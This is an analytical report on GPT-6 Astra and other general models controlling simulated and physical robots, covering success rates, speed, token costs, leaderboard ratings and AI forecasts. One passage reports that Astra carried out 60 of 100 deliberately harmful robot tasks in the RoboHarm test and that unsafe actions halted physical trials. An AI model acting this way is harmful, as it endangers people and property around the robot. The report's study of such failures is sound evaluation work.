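Astra also has difficulty telling whether it has succeeded. In a jigsaw task in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, it reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, noticed that the trial had not ended, and kept adjusting the pieces until it had pulled them apart again. In another task, the head camera showed a mug's handle overlapping a peg, and Astra concluded that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. Errors like these limit the value of extra steps, because Astra cannot correct a mistake it has not identified.

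Some mistakes cannot be corrected. Astra tipped over a cup while pouring, set it upright and carried on, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table. On long tasks, accidents can also undo finished work. In one trial, Astra put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, but pulled the headphones off their stand when it returned to straighten an earcup. Of the 12 benchmarks, Astra had its lowest success rate on LHPR-VLN, which requires a robot to navigate to several places in turn. Giving it ten times as many steps helped only modestly.

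RoboDojo's open-ended group shows the limits of learning from demonstrations most clearly. It was Astra's second-best group in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests without demonstrations. It was Astra's worst in the study with knowledge packages, where the model had to use what it had learned from the other four groups. The demonstrations apparently raised success mainly on the tasks they covered, so a company that wanted 80% success on a new task could not expect to get it from recordings of different tasks.

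The same researchers also built a simulated apartment that offers no demonstrations and does not pause. They ran only a few trials and did not calculate success rates, but they observed several failures. Astra opened a refrigerator to put away milk, then turned to carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It kept pushing an unfamiliar tap handle that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. While cooking an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but took about 90 seconds to do so, by which time the egg had charred.

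## The same model on physical robots: success, speed and cost

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested GPT-6 Astra on eight physical robots. The researchers dropped the demonstrations and knowledge packages they had used in simulation, because a new task on a physical robot usually comes without demonstrations. On most robots, Astra instead received written notes on matters such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and sometimes advice on where to grip. The physical world does not pause while Astra works out its next command, and the usual limit was 60 minutes instead of a number of steps. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged success from the physical result, regardless of what Astra reported.

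| Task | Robot | Successes | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks or tape rolls, nesting containers | Three single arms | 12 of 12 | 7 to 24 minutes |
| Folding cloth and towels | The same three arms | 8 of 11 | 9 to 196 minutes |
| Inserting a plug | The same three arms | 0 of 11 | 7 to 37 minutes |
| Grasping a toy, with Astra's own grasp code | Two arms with robot hands | 0 of 3 | 60 minutes |
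| Grasping a toy, with a human-written script | Two arms with robot hands | 3 of 3 | 9 to 26 minutes |
| Grasping a bottle, with a human-written script | Two arms with robot hands | 1 of 3 | 29 to 56 minutes |
| Finding a washing machine and pressing a button | Two arms on wheels | 2 of 2 | 41 to 52 minutes |
| Putting flowers in a basket | Two arms on wheels | 0 of 2 | 60 minutes |
| Finding a way around a room | One arm on wheels | 9 of 23 | 12 seconds to 8 minutes |
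| Picking up a toy and dropping it on the table | Humanoid | 2 of 3 | 75 and 88 minutes (successes) |
| Walking up to a table | Humanoid | 3 of 3 | 8 to 13 minutes |

The researchers also report 23 successes in 23 trials of other tasks on two-armed robots, including folding a T-shirt and wiping up a spill. They describe most of these as demonstration runs and count only the runs they report, so the result shows that Astra can do these tasks but not how often it succeeds.

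Astra's clearest success was picking up and stacking rigid objects, which it did on three different arms without training on any of them. However, a controller with a success rate of only 75% would still succeed in 12 out of 12 trials about 3% of the time. The cloth-folding results are less certain because operators judged success by different standards on different robots, and some accepted wrinkles and uneven edges.

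Robot hands were much harder for Astra. The grasp code it wrote never lifted the toy, even after Astra summarised its failures and a person gave it a hint. When it used a grasp script written by a person, it succeeded every time. Astra's general knowledge was apparently enough for it to decide what to grasp and when, but not to work out how to close the fingers.

Camera views made a big difference when the task was to put a flower in a vase. A single arm held the stem from above, so its wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the vase mouth, then inserted the flower. A policy trained on demonstrations would rarely learn to do this, because human operators look at the scene directly and have little reason to move a robot's camera. This is only one attempt on each robot, but it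 is a good example of general reasoning making up for missing training.

The poor navigation results are partly due to the harness. The robot had no map, no collision detection and no measurement of how far its wheels had turned, so the software estimated the robot's position from the commands it had sent. Astra also made mistakes of its own, sometimes forgetting that it had already reached the goal and almost never planning a way out after a collision.

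### Why extra attempts help less on hardware

Astra often succeeded in simulation by retrying, and it did poorly at plug insertion when it couldn't. On RoboDojo's charger task, it failed all 50 trials with the official step limit and no demonstrations. With demonstrations and ten times as many steps, it succeeded in all five trials. The hardware trials included neither demonstrations nor retries without penalty, so 0 successes in 11 trials is roughly what one would expect from the first simulated result.

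More time would probably not have helped, since all 11 of these trials ended within 37 minutes. On one arm, a failed first insertion typically pushed the plug into the socket hard enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. On another, two of the three trials ended in a collision fault in a joint. Astra cannot recover from such faults, whereas in a simulator the arm could have backed off and tried again. In one trial on the third arm, small pushes were moving the plug less and less after 117 tool calls, so Astra withdrew by 2.2 millimetres, reported that it could not confirm the insertion and ended the trial.

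Some of this is a limitation of the robots. A wrist that gives way on contact, or a sensor that measures force, would probably make a failed insertion less serious and allow more attempts. But current hardware can do the task. The ScaleVLA policy, trained on about 300 recordings, plugged in a charger in 17 of 25 physical trials.

Wear and heat also limit retries. During repeated grasps, the finger joints of one robot hand stalled under load, and the hand reached 62 °C, a limit Astra had set for itself. Another robot's torso overheated, which ended both flower-collecting trials after Astra had placed one of eight flowers.

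Mistakes can also hurt people or damage property. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the team that tested Astra on RoboDojo had to halt its physical trials because of unsafe actions. In a separate test, RoboHarm, Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful robot-arm tasks and refused only two. A household robot that retries for an hour would therefore need close supervision, which defeats much of the purpose of having one.

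### How slow it is

On the humanoid, the median call to Astra took about 25 seconds, and waiting for the model took up about 90% of each run. Picking up a plush toy and dropping it again, which a person does in a few seconds, took at least 75 minutes. Even if the model answered instantly, taking pictures, moving the arms and running the other software would still take six to ten minutes.

Walking and balancing leave far less time for each decision. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot had Astra specify a simulated humanoid's movements in detail. A 30-second run required 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each:

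250 × 39.86 seconds = 9,965 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

The simulator paused the physics during every call, but a physical humanoid that waited 40 seconds in mid-stride would fall over. Each call covered only 0.12 seconds of movement, so Astra would have to be about 330 times faster to run in real time.

### What it costs

The joint researchers estimate a cost of about $1 per million tokens. This is low because about 98% of the tokens are cached input, which is material the model already processed earlier in the trial. The researchers give full token counts only for simulated tasks, where Astra also had knowledge packages. The last column of the table divides the average cost of a trial by the success rate, so it includes the cost of failed trials.

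| Benchmark | Step limit | Success | Tokens per trial | Computing time per trial | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ (two-part tasks) | Official | 97.5% | 1.0 million | 53 minutes | $1 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (9 to 16 steps in a row) | Official | 82.2% | 8.9 million | 111 minutes | $11 |
| DexJoCo (robot hands) | Official | 78.2% | 7.5 million | 18 minutes | $10 |
| DexJoCo | Ten times | 87.3% | 10.6 million | 28 minutes | $12 |
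| Bench2Dex (two arms with robot hands) | Official | 25.6% | 11.2 million | 30 minutes | $44 |
| Bench2Dex | Ten times | 61.5% | 33.7 million | 95 minutes | $55 |
| RoboDojo | Official | 27.6% | 12.5 million | 55 minutes | $45 |
| RoboDojo | Ten times | 81.9% | 38.6 million | 217 minutes | $47 |

Preparing a knowledge package for these benchmarks typically adds a one-time cost of $2 to $5 per task. Some of the token counts are lower bounds because the records are incomplete.

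On RoboDojo, the longer step limit triples both the cost of a trial and the success rate, so a success costs about the same under either limit. Letting Astra continue is therefore a reasonable use of money in simulation. But $47 is far too much for most of these tasks, which include stacking bowls and hanging up mugs. Astra also computes for an average of 55 minutes, while the step limit allows at most 76 seconds of robot movement.

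Better harnesses can cut these costs. In one comparison on RoboDojo, without knowledge packages, the researchers kept only the last four exchanges in full and replaced the earlier ones with a short summary. Token use fell from 2.6 million to 0.9 million per trial, while success rose from 15.6% to 21.1%. With about 126 trials in each condition, the rise in success could be due to chance, but the drop in token use is too large to be. The cost per success fell from about $16 to $4.

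Most of the published figures for hardware are durations, but the plug trial that Astra abandoned is known to have used 10.6 million tokens, or about $11 at the same rate. Supervision may cost more than the tokens. If the person holding the emergency stop earns $20 an hour, watching the humanoid for 75 minutes costs $25.

### Learning the robot's body and reusing experience

Astra spends much of its time finding out how the robot moves, and this is easier to fix than the model's speed. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Huawei by varying what Astra received before it started a task in which a two-armed robot on wheels had to reach a lift's call button.

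| What Astra received | Time in each trial (minutes) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands only | 13.5, 7.2, 16.3 | 12.3 |
| Files describing the robot's geometry and cameras | 4.7, 6.8, 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Record of a success in simulation | 6.1, 6.4, 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Record of a success on the physical robot | 4.2, 4.5, 6.0 | 4.9 |

All 12 trials succeeded. Each of the six trials with geometry files or a simulated record was faster than all three trials with neither. If the extra material made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. The last row is harder to compare because two of its three trials began from new positions.

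The geometry files let Astra write programs that calculated the gripper's position from the joint angles, so it needed an average of 3.7 arm and head movements instead of 20. The simulated record gave it a useful starting arm position, but in two trials Astra also copied the record's initial drive to the left and then had to correct to the right.

In simulation, He and colleagues found that the form of the information mattered more than the amount. A verbal description of the robot's body did not make Astra faster, but mechanical drawings cut the average time by 43%. A written summary of an earlier success helped only slightly, even with pictures, but adding the recorded movements cut the time by 69%. A company that already has design files for its robot could get much of the benefit at almost no extra cost.

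Success in the physical trials was easier than the task sounds. The gripper only had to touch the button, because the button was stiff and its light was unreliable. A person also told Astra when it had succeeded, so it didn't have to judge whether it had finished, which is one of its main weaknesses.

### A slow model directing a fast controller

Robot engineers often split control between a fast controller, which keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints many times a second, and a slower model, which selects the robot's next action. If the fast controller is good enough, the slower model's delay matters less.

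The humanoid's walking trials are the best physical evidence for this approach with Astra. Astra sent the manufacturer's controller commands to turn, walk forward for up to 1.5 seconds or stop, and never controlled the legs directly. In one trial, it shortened its forward commands from 0.8 to 0.15 seconds as the robot approached the table. All three trials succeeded, but the robot stood still between commands, so this division of labour has only worked slowly and in a scene where nothing else moved.

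To handle objects, a robot needs a fast controller that has some knowledge of the task, such as π0.5. The two groups that combined π0.5 with Astra did so in simulation. The token counts in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* show why this combination does not yet solve the problem.

| How Astra directed π0.5 on RoboDojo | Success | Tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals and let π0.5 carry them out | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
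| Checked every movement | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| Checked four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Checked movements and used knowledge packages | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

The cheapest method did no better than π0.5 alone, and the good results required Astra to keep checking the fast controller, which brings back most of the delay. The most encouraging result came from checking four movements at a time, which used 64% fewer tokens than checking each one without lowering the success rate. A better fast controller would presumably need less checking, but making one requires more robot data.

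Galbot also reduced token use by having Astra share control with π0.5. On its ten RoboDojo tasks, the combination used 12.5 million tokens per trial, compared with 22.6 million for Astra alone. Because the combination also succeeded more often, it used 26 million tokens per success instead of 87 million. Astra still used many tokens reading proposals that it then accepted.

### Saved skills and programs

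A program can run on the robot's own computer without waiting for Astra. During one simulated attempt at the lift button, Astra wrote a short program that moved the robot forward, took a picture, checked whether the button had lit up and repeated these steps. Four rounds took 4.6 seconds. If Astra had made each decision itself, the three extra calls would have added 45 to 75 seconds.

He and colleagues turned this program into two reusable skills and tested them in 27 simulated trials that began close to the button. One skill made a single short movement and returned a new picture. The other repeated the movement until the button lit up. Astra took an average of 169 seconds without either skill, 120 with the first and 118 with the second.

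The repeating skill added almost nothing because it detected when to stop but not when it was heading the wrong way. In one trial, Astra had to call it seven times to correct the direction. A program that also measured its aiming error could save more time, and engineers have built such controllers for decades.

Nobody in this study tested the saved skills on the physical robot, where the unreliable button light would have kept the repeating skill's stopping rule from working. The closest physical evidence is the toy-grasping test, where a script written by a person worked but Astra's own code did not. Saved programs can clearly make a robot more capable, but people still had to write the important part, at least for robot hands.

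### Training smaller models from larger ones

A company could also let Astra do a task slowly many times, keep the successful attempts and train a small, fast model to copy them. Waymo already trains the models that drive its cars to imitate larger ones. Even ScaleVLA, with its very large backbone, produces a set of movements in about a fifth of a second, so a specialised model trained this way could be more than a hundred times faster than Astra.

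There is little direct evidence that this works with general models controlling robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* mentions Guava, which trains a compact model from a larger model working in a robot harness, but Guava came out before Astra.

Cost is one obstacle. At $47 per success, 50 demonstrations of an average RoboDojo task would cost about $2,400 and take more than 200 hours of computing time. Running simulations in parallel makes the time manageable, but on hardware each parallel attempt needs its own robot. A person can often record 50 demonstrations of a simple task in less than an hour. Developers would also have to remove Astra's long pauses from the recordings, because idle seconds were enough to teach Cowling's robot arm not to move.

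## Rankings across many models, and what explains the jump of late 2026

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show what one general model can do, but the general-model claim also requires newer models to keep improving. Checking that requires comparing many models on one scale. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards. For example, one simulator that matches real-world performance well still lists only the policies its developers chose for their paper.

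Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents the Robot Intelligence Index, the most ambitious attempt to rate specialised robot models and general models on a common scale. It concludes that progress sped up enormously after August 2026. Playground sells evaluations (the same page invites developers to request one), so it benefits from interest in a fast-moving ranking. That is a reason to look for outside evidence, and some exists.

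### What a rating means

Averaging scores across benchmarks would be misleading, because 40% on a hard benchmark can be a better result than 90% on an easy one, and few policies have taken every test. The index instead rests on comparisons within a benchmark. Its scale works like the Elo ratings that Zheng and colleagues used for game-playing agents. The gap between two ratings gives the odds that one policy outscores the other on the same benchmark:

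odds = 10^(gap / 400)

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of about 120 means 2 to 1. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, is rated about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is rated 2051. The gap is about 800 points, so the odds are 10^2, or about 100 to 1.

Taken literally, these odds mean that π0 would come out ahead on one benchmark in 101. Nobody has 101 robot benchmarks, so odds this long must come partly from chains of comparisons. If policy A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, the formula gives A odds of 100 to 1 over C, even if A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. This works well when every benchmark depends on the same skill, but less well in robotics, where GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the specialised models on open-ended instructions and far behind them on precision.

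The odds also don't measure how much better the winner is. A policy that scored one point more than its rival on every benchmark would have a huge rating advantage. Playground describes a ninefold rise in the odds as a ninefold increase in "relative capabilities", which readers could easily take to mean that robots are nine times as useful. π0 is also now a weak baseline. NVIDIA ranks it 20th on the RoboLab leaderboard, with 27 successes in 420 trials on one part of the benchmark and one success in 220 on another.

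### How large was the jump?

The fitted trend over two years has the leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubling about every five months, but the pace was uneven. The odds rose only 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, a doubling every nine or ten months, and then rose more than ninefold in three months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

Most of the jump came in eight days. GPT-6 Astra, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and two specialised robot models had each held the lead at around 20 to 1. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised it to 104 to 1. Nine of the ten highest-rated policies are less than three months old. According to Playground, specialised robot models are still improving at about the slower two-year pace.

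The share of tasks solved is easier to interpret than the ratings. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2025, the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 17% of the tasks. The best policy's share rose to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. On precision tasks, the leader's odds did not measurably improve for a year, then rose 21-fold in three months.

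A test on physical robots also found a large improvement. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. XDOF's protocol calls for 30 trials of each task, or 480 per model, so the 21.6-point gap is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

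Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) adds a benchmark that appeared after both leading models were released, so their developers can't have trained on its scores. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. It had five practice runs per task, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. The top two are in the same order in Playground's index. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any items into the washing machine.

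Reliability on hard physical tasks is also still poor. In Playground, the best general model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens.

### Better coding explains only part of it

General models often control robots by writing code, so we would expect models that code well to control robots well. Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both lists had the same order. Part of this correlation may exist only because newer models are better at most things.

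Playground then fitted a line to the 13 models released before October and looked at where the newer ones fell.

| Model | Points above the coding line | What that means in odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 9 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (one robot benchmark only) | 237 | 4 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 3 to 1 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon sits close to the line. Its coding scores are nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, with an average percentile of 84 against 86, which suggests that strong coding ability is not enough by itself to produce a jump in robot control. Carbon's coding percentile was 20 points higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317.

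General intelligence does not account for the gap either. When Playground also controlled for Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 362 points above expectation and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 186 above. A line fitted to 13 models is only a rough guide, but both models stayed above it every time Playground resampled the earlier models.

Playground says that AI companies have probably started to train their models specifically for robots, but that its public results cannot identify the cause of the jump in late 2026.

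### Was it size?

If size caused the jump, larger models should have made the gains, and smaller models of the same generation should have lagged. The September release fits this fairly well. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. But a company can use extra computing power for more data or practice instead of more parameters, and OpenAI's launch page does not give a parameter count.

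The November jump fits much less well. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the token price by 20%. Companies cut prices for many reasons, but a much larger model would normally cost more to run. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is probably much smaller, yet it is also well above the coding line.

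Size may still help within a generation. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 17 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated humanoid. ScaleVLA is the closest thing to a controlled test at this scale, but its largest backbone differed from the others in more than size, so its results can't establish whether size helps.

### Other explanations

A model could learn useful spatial skills without any robot data. Controlling a computer requires finding a small button in an image and moving a pointer to it, and designing a machine part requires reasoning about 3D shapes. If training on these tasks caused the jump, scores for screen pointing, 3D design and robot control should rise together.

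In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on a test of locating items on a screen, up from 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 95.9% on a computer-aided design benchmark, up from 83.3%. Its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Williams also connects the model's skill with robots to its jump in spatial reasoning, which I find the most convincing explanation for September. Playground could test this explanation for November by adding screen pointing and 3D design to the abilities it controls for. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rating then fell back to the line, robot data would not be needed to explain it.

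Longer reasoning before each movement might also explain the jump. If so, the same model should do better when it is allowed to reason for longer, and better results should use more tokens. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested this on older Anthropic models and mostly found little effect. The main exception was Claude Mythos Preview, whose score on navigation tasks ranged from 40 to 54 depending on the reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra also fits this explanation poorly, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says it needs fewer output tokens on demanding tasks than its predecessor. This may not hold for robot control, which OpenAI does not discuss there.

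If robot data explains the jump instead, models whose developers used it should do better with robots than their other abilities suggest, models without it should stay near the line, and the largest gains should be in movement and contact. Most of the results match. The outliers come from two companies, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stayed close to the line. Precision and work with rope and cloth improved sharply. OpenAI could have such data, since it has robotics staff. One of them had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

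However, training on screens and 3D models could produce much the same pattern if only some companies did it. The timing doesn't identify the cause either. Vedder says GPT-6 Astra's pretraining already included recordings of remotely operated robots, but that model was much closer to the coding line than its successor. If robot data caused the November jump, OpenAI must have added more of it or found a better way to use it.

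Neither company's public statements resolve this. The GPT-6 Astra launch page does not mention robot training data, and the GPT-6.2 page has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and security but none on robotics. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues described what a general-purpose chat model "with no robotics training" could do, but that was four months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

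The July results from Berman and colleagues are still good evidence that general progress carries over to robots to some extent. On their suite of robot tasks, the composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. They attribute the improvement to skills such as better vision, more consistent handling of numbers and a better grasp of three-dimensional space. But absolute performance was low. When the models had to move a simulated arm themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of the tasks.

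### How much could be the harness?

A better harness could also raise scores quickly, for old models as well as new ones. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the gripper's camera image to learn which object was under the cursor and how far away that object was. Success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Outside robotics, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning.

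RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, reduces this problem by running every general model through the same harness. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, which is effectively a tie. So part of GPT-6 Astra's reputation may have come from the work people put into its harnesses. All four general models did worse than a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

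The same tests show which parts of a harness matter. Without a report of how far each movement missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier actions, the system put blocks into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

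Harnesses probably do not explain the whole November jump, because GPT-6.2 Astra leads by a wide margin on the simulated humanoid, where every model practised under the same rules. The harnesses' contribution would be easy to measure by running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same robot, each with both the September and the November software.

My best guess is that targeted training, on robots or on closely related spatial tasks, did more than size to cause the November jump. If the companies used large amounts of robot data, the newest general models are partly specialised robot models, and their success supports the robot-data claim as much as the general-model claim. If the companies used only screens, code and 3D design, the models' success is much stronger evidence that robots can improve as a by-product of other work.

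### Will the pace last until November 2027?

Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter.

Time and cost fall only because fewer attempts fail. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success costs $115, an attempt costs about $11.50. At the same cost per attempt, nine successes in ten would bring the cost of a success to about $13, close to Playground's figure. The projection therefore assumes that attempts get no faster or cheaper, which may be too pessimistic. OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cached input made up about 98% of the tokens in earlier robot tests.

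The assumed pace matters far more. The table extends three different trends from today's 104 to 1.

| Pace | Growth in odds over a year | Odds over π0 in November 2027 | Hardest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since September 2026 | about 1,350-fold | 140,000 to 1 | about 90% |
| Two-year trend | 5.3-fold | 550 to 1 | about 25% |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4-fold | 250 to 1 | about 16% |

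The first two completion rates come from Playground. They imply that the odds of completing a task grow roughly as the index odds to the power of 0.6, and applying the same rule to the slower pace gives the 16%. XDOF's physical tests give some support for this rule. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index odds rose 6.2-fold and the odds of success on XDOF's tasks rose 2.9-fold, which corresponds to a power of 0.58.

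The five-week doubling time is much less reliable than the conversion. Playground fitted it to the 12 weeks from two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra to six days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. A window that starts just before one jump and ends just after another will make growth look fast. If Playground had published in the first week of November, when the lead was still near 20 to 1, it would have found a much slower trend. Two models from two companies account for most of the rise, and a year of growth at that rate would require a long series of similar jumps.

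The set of benchmarks also changes as developers add new ones and models saturate old ones. On a saturated benchmark, two policies that score 97% and 98% can swap places by luck. If one policy came first on every benchmark, an ordinary fit of this kind would put no upper limit on its rating, so odds of 140,000 to 1 would have little meaning. The five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025 avoid some of these problems, but forecasts based on them depend just as much on the assumed rate of progress. At the recent rate of 18 percentage points a quarter, the best policies would reliably complete every task by September 2027, but at the previous year's rate of 8 points a year, they would complete 51% by November 2027.

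The cause of the jump also affects how long it can last. If companies have just begun to use robot data, the first batch may bring the largest gain, as it did for Xiaomi's robots. A better harness also brings a one-time gain. If the cause is broader spatial training, models may have more room to improve, because computers can generate screens and 3D scenes in almost unlimited amounts.

By the end of February 2027, the leading policy would be rated nearly 2,400 at the five-week pace and about 2,130 at the two-year pace, so we will know within a year which trend is closer.

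## How timeline models and scenarios have treated robotics

Playground's projection is unusual because it starts from the measured success of robot policies. Most forecasts about AI as a whole either leave robots out by covering only work that people can do at a computer, assume that capable robots will follow from general AI progress, or, in a few cases, treat robotics as a separate problem with its own delays. This choice can move the forecast date for automated physical work by decades.

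### Forecasts without robots

The best-known timeline models estimate when somebody could afford to train a sufficiently powerful model. In a review of forecasts made up to 2022, Epoch AI gave the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model half of the weight it assigned to explicit models. Cotra's model uses biology to estimate how much computation training would need. The estimates run from about 10^24 operations, at the low end of what a brain performs in a lifetime, to 10^52 for all of evolution. The model then projects when better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets will make that training affordable. Its median date for transformative AI, which would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is 2052.

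None of these inputs concerns robots. The model treats compute as the scarce resource, but in robotics, recorded data has usually been scarcer. A company could afford the training run in 2052 and still lack the data to teach a robot to fold laundry. Robots could also become useful much earlier, with far less compute than a brain uses.

Other forecasts in the review contain even less about physical work. One model treats AI research since 1956 as a series of failed trials, and its median falls after 2100. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, predicted when an AI would pass a difficult version of the Turing test (median 2043), which a system could do without any physical work.

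Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. It extends benchmark trends in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, and says that by 2030 "anything physical in scientific R&D will have advanced proportionally less than anything digital".

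The report's rule for forecasting abilities is that "prediction requires existing progress on a relevant benchmark". This is a sensible way to estimate the minimum future progress, but a forecaster using it would have missed the robot results of autumn 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of RoboDojo trials, so there was hardly a trend to extend before GPT-6 Astra reached 22.5% with the same harness. In mathematics, similarly, the report's example of a task that had improved little with scaling was autonomously proving a substantial new theorem, which AI systems now do.

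Automation forecasts can depend heavily on whether they include robots. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, both of Epoch AI, expect AI to handle all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by about 2034 or 2035, though Edelman's 90% interval runs from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla expects physical work to take longer, because matching the output of billions of workers would require billions of machines. He estimates that tasks people can do entirely remotely make up about 30% of US working time.

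Sevilla's rule of thumb is that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds one percentage point to that year's economic growth. Raising growth from the usual 2% to 10% would therefore mean automating 8% of tasks a year, which would use up the tasks that can be done remotely in less than four years. Growth of 30% would nearly use them up in one year. This fits his view that cognitive automation could sustain 10% growth for a few years, but that much faster growth needs robots.

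Edelman is less sure that robots will be such an obstacle. AI could run huge numbers of experiments in parallel to design cheaper robots. It could also guide unskilled people through skilled manual jobs, watching through a phone camera and correcting their mistakes. Sevilla thinks redirecting workers like this might raise robot production by 50%, but not much more, since the factories would still have the same number of machines.

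### Robots that follow from superintelligence

In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, advances in robotics follow from general AI progress. AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by December. They then design robots that are "both better than existing robots and cheaper to produce", and by the end of 2028 special economic zones produce a million of them a month. Because the superintelligent systems solve whatever problems remain in robotics, nobody has to spend years recording demonstrations.

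Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. *AI 2027*'s argument that AI researchers will find better algorithms addresses only the limits on AI progress, and the scenario relies on comparisons for factories.

The notes to AI 2027 compare the conversion of factories to robot production with the Second World War, when car factories switched to planes and tanks. The conversion to robots goes about five times faster in the scenario, because a million superintelligences organise it. Ford recently took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, so a fivefold speed-up would cut that to about two months. The notes call the factor of five a reasonable guess and give no calculation for it.

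Another comparison uses Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons and produces its own weight in cars every five months. The scenario suggests from this that a fully robotic economy could double in less than a year. But a car plant assembles materials and parts from many other factories, and it makes cars rather than presses, furnaces and chip-making machines. A fair calculation would include the weight of the whole supply chain and count only output that helps to build more of it.

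The scenario also cites the fact that insects can double their numbers in weeks and bacteria in hours. These examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are very weak evidence about when engineers will achieve it.

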